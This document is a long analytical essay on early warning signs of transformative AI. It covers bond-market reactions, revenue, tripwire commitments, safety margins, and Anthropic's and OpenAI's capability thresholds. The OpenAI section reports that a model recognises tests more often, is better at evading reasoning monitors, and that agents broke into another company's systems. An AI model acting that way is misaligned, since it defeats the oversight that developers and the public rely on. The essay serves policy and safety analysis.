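Uncertainty can also cancel the effect of expected growth on interest rates. Chow and colleagues subtract Var/(2*σ*²) from the interest rate, where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose AI raises expected growth from 1 to 3 per cent but also raises its standard deviation from almost zero to 20 percentage points. Higher expected growth adds two points to the interest rate, but extra precautionary saving lowers it by two, so it stays at 2 per cent.

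Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues discuss one reason this might matter, which is that people who expect to be rich may still want to save if AI leads to valuable new products, such as a treatment that adds decades of life. That saving could keep interest rates low. Rates might also stay low if people care only about how their consumption compares with other people's. The prospect of extinction would raise interest rates in either case.

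### How bonds react to new AI models

Long-term interest rates depend on so much else that their level is weak evidence about AI. Economists can instead study how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The paper tracks yields on ordinary and inflation-protected US government bonds for 30 trading days before and after each release. It includes the days before because some outsiders had tried the models early.

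Yields fell after the release. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points for some maturities and lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also found declines in an earlier version, which covered only 2023 and 2024.

The paper checks in two ways whether chance could explain the result. First, it compares the changes in yields around the release dates with those around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Second, it keeps the real dates but shifts the yield series by up to 199 trading days, which preserves the spacing between releases. The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds.

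| Days before and after each release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The longer periods overlap heavily, since 30 periods of 61 days each fall within about 800 trading days. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of the releases, but this works fully only if each release has the same effect.

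They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This makes coincidence less likely, because there is no obvious reason why unrelated economic news would line up with changes in the forecasts.

The fall in yields after AI model releases is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict, since good news about AI should raise yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the fall means that the average release lowers either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why an impressive new AI model would do either.

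Several explanations allow yields to fall while investors expect faster growth:

- AI may shift wealth from people who hold safe bonds to people who hold shares, so that bond buyers expect to be worse off.
- Most of the gains may go to rich households, which save more of their income and so increase the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, likewise question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations.

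*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compared open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. That would fit the idea that investors care who will receive the gains from AI as well as how large they will be.

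Bond markets may well be reacting to AI. Stanford's lab treats a rise in real interest rates as a sign of transformative AI, but AI releases that lead forecasters to expect it sooner seem to lower those rates. Until economists can explain this mismatch, neither a rise nor a fall would be a good reason to raise an alarm.

### Revenue, adoption and young workers

Revenue is easier to interpret because customers pay for something AI does now. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a later figure of nearly $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports over $65 billion for Anthropic, based on one source.

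If these reports are right, the two companies have a combined revenue of about $135 billion a year, just over 0.1% of world output. That level is compatible with a slow path, but if their revenue kept tripling every year, it would approach 10% of world output in four years.

AI companies' revenue can grow fast for several reasons. Customers may be replacing a lot of human work, or they may be running experiments that they will later abandon. Some customers are start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money, and their spending would shrink if investment dried up. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to know how many customers renew their contracts after a year or two, and whether those customers' own costs have fallen.

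Adoption has grown more slowly. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. But a firm that drafts the occasional email with AI counts the same as one that has automated a department.

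McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closer to measuring how deeply firms use AI. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may need time to reorganise before they benefit, competition may force them to pass the gains on to customers, or the agents may not be very useful. If the first explanation is right, profits should rise at the firms that adopted agents earliest. A survey that followed the same firms for several years could test this.

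Young workers may show the effects of AI first, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers.

AI is a plausible cause, since beginners often do the well-defined tasks that AI does best. But many of the exposed jobs are in software and other industries that hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Employers might also be hiring less because they expect AI to improve, in which case the figures would reflect their forecasts more than AI's current abilities. If AI is the cause, the gap should widen as models improve and also appear in exposed jobs outside the technology industry. A gap caused by the earlier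 hiring boom should close as the effects of that boom fade.

Even a large effect on entry-level workers would be far smaller than that of the industrial revolution, because companies could employ fewer junior programmers and still depend on people for most of their work. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a free platform with frequently updated data on jobs, growth and adoption, which should at least help people notice a wider change sooner.

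### Does output change too late?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks faster economic growth may come too late to serve as a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could come before world output accelerates.

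GDP measures the value of what people produce, which is a poor guide to who holds power. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru destroyed two empires without any jump in world output. Similarly, an AI system could become extremely good at research, hacking or persuasion inside one company before other firms had used it to produce anything. New factories take years to build, and statisticians publish output figures months late and then revise them. Because growth also varies from year to year, a real acceleration might take another year or two to stand out.

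The opposing view is that slow diffusion is evidence of AI's limits. If AI could do half of all paid work cheaply, firms would have a strong motive to use it, and their competitors would have to follow. Weak effects on output therefore suggest that AI is less capable than its test scores imply, or that obstacles such as regulation and physical work will hold it back. An early reader of Nordhaus's paper objected that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. In the lab's June edition, Phil Trammell, an economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, saw little evidence of rapid automation in the macroeconomic data.

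Nordhaus replied that earlier technologies made workers more productive, while a singularity would replace human intelligence itself. Cutting a cockpit crew from two pilots to one doubles the remaining pilot's output, but cutting it to none removes the need for labour altogether. Such a technology might spread faster than electricity did, particularly if AI could install it. But firms still need people to reorganise their work around AI, and the historical comparison is most convincing on this point.

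A year of ordinary growth should lower a forecast of imminent transformation more than a forecast of one several years away. Suppose ordinary growth this year has a probability of 95 per cent if no transformation is near, and 40 per cent if one will arrive within two years. A forecaster who began with a 20 per cent probability of arrival within two years should lower it to about 10 per cent. If the transformation is five years away, ordinary growth this year might have a probability of 80 per cent, so a 20 per cent forecast of arrival at that time would fall only to about 17 per cent.

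These figures assume that transformation comes through the economy. If Kokotajlo is right that the decisive change could happen inside an AI company, ordinary growth would be almost as likely just before that change as at any other time, so observing it should hardly alter the forecast. Economic output is therefore a reasonable check on claims that the whole economy will change within a year or two, but a poor indicator for a government that needs five years' notice or is mainly worried about losing control of AI.

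## Deciding in advance what a signal will trigger

An early warning does little good if people spend the lead time arguing about what to do. Companies and governments can settle part of that argument beforehand by promising a specific response to a specific reading, or by writing a plan that names the conditions for changing it. They can also keep watching and decide once the evidence arrives. A firm promise allows the fastest response, but that response may turn out to be the wrong one.

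### Tripwires

A tripwire is a reading chosen in advance to trigger a stated response. The promise to respond that way is an if-then commitment. Its general form, which the newsletter Transformer takes from Holden Karnofsky, is that if an AI model has capability X, its developer must put risk mitigations Y in place.

A workable commitment also needs a test for the capability that triggers it. A company might promise that if a model can guide untrained volunteers through the hardest steps of making a pathogen, the company will keep the model private until outside testers have tried and failed to extract that help. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six future capabilities that could warrant commitments like this.

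The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that sceptics can sign a promise to act if a given signal appears without conceding that the danger is near. If keeping the promise would cost a company a certain sum, an executive who sees a 2 per cent chance that it will ever apply expects to lose 2 per cent of that sum, and may accept this in return for public trust. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by the 2025 AI summit in France.

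The same arithmetic makes the promise hard to keep. Once the executive concludes from test scores that it will almost certainly apply, its expected cost rises from 2 to nearly 100, and the executive has a strong reason to reinterpret the test or rewrite the promise. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check the test results and object if the company does nothing.

The first version of a threshold will probably be wrong, so some revision is desirable. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, favours releasing risk frameworks early and improving them with experience, as companies do with their products. But a company that is free to revise a threshold could also drop it just before reaching it. One safeguard would be to let companies tighten a commitment immediately but loosen it only after, say, six months' public notice.

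### Setting the safety margin

A tripwire has to come before the danger, because a response takes time. If the response takes *R* months and the measured capability doubles every *D* months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*) in the meantime. So the highest safe trigger is

trigger = danger level / 2^(*R*/*D*).

If a response takes six months and AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, before the response is complete. So if danger begins at a time horizon of 40 hours, the response must start when the horizon reaches about 14 hours.

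That margin applies if someone notices the crossing immediately, progress doesn't speed up and the measurement is accurate. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, and each row includes the allowances from the rows above it.

| The margin allows for | Factor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month response | 2.8 | 14 hours |
| Two months between tests | 4.0 | 10 hours |
| A doubling time that falls to three months | 6.3 | 6.3 hours |
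| A true horizon twice as long as the measured one | 12.7 | 3.1 hours |

If these problems don't occur and progress continues at the original pace, the most cautious trigger would start the response almost 15 months before the danger level, and the precaution would be in place nearly nine months earlier than necessary. A lower trigger also leaves more time for progress to stall, in which case the precaution may never be needed.

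Sudden jumps are harder to allow for. Claude Mythos Preview came about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and had an 80 per cent time horizon about four times as long. With a similar gain, the successor to a model with a 13-hour horizon would reach 52 hours. The earlier model would not have set off the 14-hour trigger, and its successor would already be past the danger level. Developers can reduce this risk by testing models during training or by forecasting a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones.

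Preparing the response can help more than setting an earlier trigger. If officials have drafted the rules and trained the staff, so that the response takes one month instead of six, the factor falls to 1.2 and the trigger can be as high as 34 hours. They would then impose the costly part of the response later, with better evidence.

The hardest number to justify is the danger level itself. Nobody knows at what time horizon AI becomes dangerous, and the answer probably differs between hacking, biology and AI research. Any margin set below that level is also arbitrary, however precise it is, so a plan should also state what would happen if the level turned out to be wrong.

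### Plans with signposts

Planners in other fields have developed methods for that situation. James Dewar of the research organisation RAND described one that he and his colleagues had developed for the US Army in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). It has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends.
2. Pick out those that could plausibly fail and would ruin the plan if they did.
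3. For each of these, choose signposts, which are observations suggesting that the assumption is starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a government's AI plan assumes that it will have two years to legislate after the first sign of a dangerous capability. A signpost might be evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company. As a shaping action, the government could require companies to report dangerous capabilities before release, which would give it more notice. As a hedging action, it could draft emergency legislation now.

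A signpost reopens the plan without committing the government to any particular response. This is useful if the right response will depend on events nobody can foresee. But the government may then change nothing, and outsiders can't easily accuse it of breaking a promise.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed a more definite version for water management in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out what conditions would make each measure stop meeting its objectives, then map which other measures could replace it. Suppose a dike is adequate until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea is rising one centimetre a year, and a higher dike takes 20 years to build. The planners must start building when the sea has risen 30 centimetres. They calculate the safety margin in the same way as for AI, except that they subtract the rise expected during construction instead of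 dividing by a growth factor.

The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones. If a city builds houses beside the dike, it may no longer be able to widen the dike. Similarly, if a company publishes a model's trained parameters, it can no longer restrict who uses the model. The method is harder to apply to AI than to sea level. The sea rises slowly and a gauge measures it directly, whereas AI can improve greatly between committee meetings, and experts may disagree about whether the test measures the right thing.

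### Continuing assessment

Some experts are wary of fixing a response in advance at all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that RAND published in April, recommend watching five areas:

| Area | Status in early 2026 | What to watch | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Expert level on some tests, well below it on more novel tasks | Tests of reasoning that memory can't solve | Are current methods enough? |
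| Automation of AI research | Reported gains in productivity, but people direct the research | Share of tasks automated, contributions to new directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic usefulness | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | Productivity, depth of adoption | How fast will AI spread? |
| Investment in computing power | Largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Cost of training, whether extra computing power still helps | Are returns diminishing? |
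| Sensitive capabilities | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Security tests by suitable agencies | Has knowledge become the ability to act? |

They give several reasons not to turn these indicators into automatic tripwires. Capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances. AI has also passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy.

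The last reason is weaker than the others. No government had promised to do anything when AI passed the bar exam, so governments' inaction doesn't show that they would ignore a promise. The example is better evidence that people choose poor thresholds, since a government that had promised drastic action at that point would probably have regretted it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, draws the opposite conclusion from similar history. It lists commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that companies should pause now because AI has since done or nearly done everything on the list. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses each warning after it arrives. But in hindsight it is easy to write a commitment that events have already triggered, and a person writing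 in 2020 might have required more than the appearance of deception in a test.

The RAND review is also less opposed to triggers than its warning suggests. Its summary recommends "clear reassessment triggers", which would require officials to reconsider their assumptions without telling them what to do next. Examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research.

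The trigger in the second example may come too late. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. Leading research is not the same as substantially automating it, but if a measure can rise that fast, a government that needs six months to respond should not wait for it to reach 50 per cent.

The table also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. By September, OpenAI had concluded that one of its models could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Readers would hardly expect this from the table's row on sensitive capabilities. Even in February, one model scored about 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which the table lists as an example of tasks well beyond current AI. Language models drafted most of the review while researchers directed and checked the work, but any annual or half-yearly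 assessment would have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues call for more frequent monitoring in case powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

Their most practical suggestion is to match each policy to a different type of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in pre-release tests. Support for workers can respond to job losses and wages, if governments have already built the systems to deliver it. Investment in research and skills should continue whatever the forecasts, because starting and stopping it is wasteful.

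### Anthropic's thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its if-then commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

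A serious argument for this change is that if one company pauses alone, a less careful one may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted the same condition, none would pause, however dangerous their models became.

A later version of the policy, effective from July 2026, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

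- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

On 6 November, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold. The day before, METR had estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but was speaking for herself, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

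The threshold is difficult to apply because both the estimate and the baseline are uncertain. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, which may not be the rate METR used as its baseline. If the fastest rate was 20 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, which adds a safety margin but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

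On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its investor prospectus that it had met the threshold. The amendment, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), attributes the decision to the overall rate of progress and expectations of future models, not to observations of current ones. A day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the amendment is about where the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model.

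Outside reviewers may disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Almost four months passed between that date and the November announcement, and at recent rates the time horizon doubles in about that long. The response time used to set a safety margin should therefore include the time people will spend disputing a reading.

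Outsiders can judge Anthropic's announcement only by what follows it. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised that Anthropic's analysis would explain where the company stands relative to its policy and describe new steps to strengthen safety and security.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached it. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

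- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. Together, these results are more convincing than any one score, because leaked answers could not explain all of them.

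OpenAI took many of the precautions before the final rating. It had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and closer monitoring among the safeguards. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

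The company in effect set a low alarm threshold by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that must rule out a danger before proceeding may act when the probability is only a few per cent, instead of waiting for proof, which would mean a probability close to 100 per cent. This stricter rule is reasonable for a two-week pause but would be very hard to apply to a permanent ban, because almost no test can completely rule out a danger.

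The lower level also gave useful warning. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, about seven months before it declared Astra Critical. If safeguards for a Critical model take longer than that to build, OpenAI would have had to start on them before any model reached High.

OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached Critical, because the company concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The same company therefore judged the capability, the safeguards and its own decision. When testers tried to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51). The overall risk also depends on how well OpenAI's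 other protections work, including its systems for detecting suspicious accounts.

In November, OpenAI reached a threshold for AI research as well. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, the first publicly released OpenAI model with that rating. According to OpenAI, neither the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol nor any of the earlier GPT-5.6 models reached High.

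The company's five tests included finding out why research experiments had failed, speeding up calculations on OpenAI's chips and training a small language model faster. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Astra cut the small model's training time by an average of 42.87 per cent and Sol by 14.59 per cent, so Astra's version ran about 1.75 times as fast as the original and Sol's about 1.17 times. These tests are relevant to AI research, but success on a small model doesn't establish how much Astra speeds up the training of a large one.

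Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before using the new Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI studied the model's behaviour, isolated its own research systems better and built Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's tasks. This response fits the threshold, because a model that helps build its successors could corrupt the research behind them.

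Yet thezvi also quotes findings that GPT-6.2 Astra more often recognises when it is being tested and, in some tests, is better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it, and so could appear to be below a threshold it has passed. Evading monitors could make the company's response less effective even after it has noticed that the model crossed the threshold. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore check whether its monitors still work each time a more capable model arrives, and have another safeguard ready if they don't.

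### A limit that companies could share

Companies would have one less reason to abandon a threshold if it applied to every leading company, because a company that stopped would not fall behind. A shared threshold requires a measure that companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first, broad stage of its training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI published its own figures and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes the industry will agree on common limits.

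Models divide text into different pieces, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with 100 bits of uncertainty about it. The one that divides the passage into 50 pieces has 2 bits per piece and a perplexity of 2², or 4, while the one that divides it into 40 has 2.5 bits per piece and a perplexity of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Measuring uncertainty per character would remove this difference, though the companies would still have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

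A more serious problem is that perplexity leaves out later training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart and the later model can reason far better. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Such a limit could still be useful alongside tests of the finished model's abilities, because a company can measure perplexity before it spends months on later training.

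### Resilience or early restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restricting powerful models is the best protection. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would strengthen defences outside the model, for example by helping companies find flaws in their own software and setting up systems for reporting accidents.

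Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A request for a persuasive email may come from a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email filter can detect the suspicious link in the message. They also argue that restrictions concentrate powerful AI in a few companies. If one of those companies loses control of a model, a society that relied on the restrictions may have no other defence. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do considerable harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

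Recent restrictions give some support to this view. Infobae reports that OpenAI's limits make the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work, so the limits also hinder people who repair software. Good defences evidently still make a difference. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

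But resilience takes time to build. A model may find a software flaw in a few hours, while a hospital takes months to install the fix on all its computers. Some harms, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, might spread before anyone could recover. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. They think being unprepared for such a capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too early.

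They also present the case against excessive caution. Complex rules favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued because of a restriction.

The disagreement depends largely on whether defenders can move as fast as attackers. If they can, open access helps more than it harms, because more people have a reason to fix a system than to attack it. If they can't, a temporary restriction could give them a head start. OpenAI plans to give access to Astra's advanced functions first to a small group of testers, then to more people who defend computer systems. This will help only if defenders repair the most important flaws before a less careful developer releases a comparable model.

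Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against long-lasting bans on general-purpose models than against a short delay for one dangerous function. The case for early restriction is strongest where the harm would be quick and permanent. Even then, governments would need better defences, because the restriction might fail or another country might not adopt it.

### How much evidence a response needs

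A small extension of the cost-loss rule shows why it matters whether people can undo a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs *C* if the event happens and *K* if the alarm is false, and averts a loss of *L*. Acting is worthwhile if

*p* > *K* / (*L* − *C* + *K*).

With *L* at 100 and *C* at 10, the probability needed depends heavily on *K*:

| If the alarm is false, the precaution | *K* | Probability needed |
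|---|---|---|
| can end after three months | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| must run its full course | 10 | 10% |
| does lasting damage | 40 | 31% |

An official can therefore act on much weaker evidence if the precaution is easy to reverse. For AI, this suggests a range of responses:

| Response | How easily can people undo it? | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Request data or repeat a test | There is almost nothing to undo | One ambiguous reading |
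| Add monitoring or limit a dangerous function | Within weeks, although users lose time | A danger that tests can't rule out |
| Delay a release or pause a large training run | Within months, at considerable expense | Different kinds of test that agree, with a safety margin |
| Ban a type of system by law or treaty | Perhaps only after years | Several independent lines of evidence, and good reason to think the ban would work |

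These are starting points, since even a low probability of a large enough loss could justify a response with serious drawbacks. A pause may also be less reversible than it looks, because the company can't recover the lead it lost to a rival by restarting its computers. This is why Anthropic's condition about competitors matters so much.

Failing to act on a warning can also be irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day, but nobody can recall a model whose trained parameters thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing the parameters should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model through a website, and modest evidence of danger is enough to justify delaying publication by a few months.

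A government can make a precaution easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date and stating which test results would end it sooner. Officials would then have to justify keeping it, rather than critics having to justify removing it. That protects against precautions that outlast their purpose, but if the danger lasts for years, supporters will have to win the same argument at every renewal.

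## Why sound warnings can fail to produce action

People may ignore a warning even when it is accurate and early. A plan with tripwires or signposts makes this less likely, but someone must still announce that one has been reached, and others must be willing to act.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded to the smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors pretending not to care, only 10 per cent responded.

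If each member of a group had been as likely to respond as a student who was alone, at least one member would have responded in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups (38 per cent).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the same behaviour could stop people preparing for artificial general intelligence. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) attributes the result to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so people act calm while they watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not recall leaving a building for an alarm that turned out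 to be real.

He expects no AI development short of general intelligence itself to have this effect. Experts may feel sure that a technology is far away when it is very close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. If experts would say "fifty years" whether a technology was near or far, their saying so is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

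Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. They better support his narrower point that the date of an invention depends on what the leading team knows, while everyone else estimates that date from their own knowledge. For example, most people learned that nuclear weapons existed from the news of Hiroshima.

He also listed what prominent AI researchers said would convince them that general intelligence was near. One sign was seeing how to build it with their current tools, which would come too late to be a warning. Another was finding that their own work no longer felt difficult, which may never happen because companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still hard. The third was being impressed by a machine's conversation. That has happened to many people since 2022, and researchers still disagree about how near general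 intelligence is.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are waiting for better evidence. They should imagine that everyone else shares their present forecast and thinks it right to act. If acting now then seems reasonable, they were waiting for other people's approval rather than evidence.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing as well. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left readily when someone in a vest told them to.

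Grace thinks fire alarms help by waking people, making an unbearable noise, and giving people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, someone in authority will also object if they stay. A company or government could create the same kind of authority for AI by ordering staff to respond when a test result reaches a certain level. Grace points out that people who write such a rule long before an emergency don't look frightened, which is another argument for deciding in advance.

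She also thinks people often respond to danger without any alarm. For example, one person asks whether the others can smell something, a second agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition, until it led to the Asilomar conference of 1975. Small groups investigated damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their theory in 1976. Several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible.

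These examples show that people can act on disputed evidence, but not how often they do, because warnings that everyone ignored are harder to remember. Replacing the gas in spray cans was also far cheaper than delaying AI would be.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model shows how Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right about different groups. Suppose 100 people are in a building, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, the first person's departure prompts the second's, and eventually everyone leaves. But if the person who was waiting for one other to leave waits for two instead, only the first person leaves. The two crowds are almost equally worried, so a crowd that seems calm may be very close to acting, and encouraging the second person may achieve more than giving everyone further evidence.

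Embarrassment may not be the whole explanation either. Students who had ignored the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two for a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people responded less to an emergency that others could also see, even though the others couldn't see how they responded. If calm companions change what people believe as well as what they dare to do, an organisation should collect each adviser's forecast in writing before the advisers meet.

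### Lessons from surprise attacks

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shows how much clearer a signal looks after the event. American codebreakers intercepted a Japanese message of September 1941 asking the consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, area by area. The request now looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and officials could take it as a sign of Japanese thoroughness.

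On 27 November, Washington sent the commanders in Hawaii a general warning that Japan might attack at any moment, but it did not make clear what they should protect against. General Walter Short, who led the army there, thought sabotage was the main danger and ordered his men to park their aircraft close together so they would be easier to guard. When Japan attacked ten days later, this left the aircraft more vulnerable to bombing.

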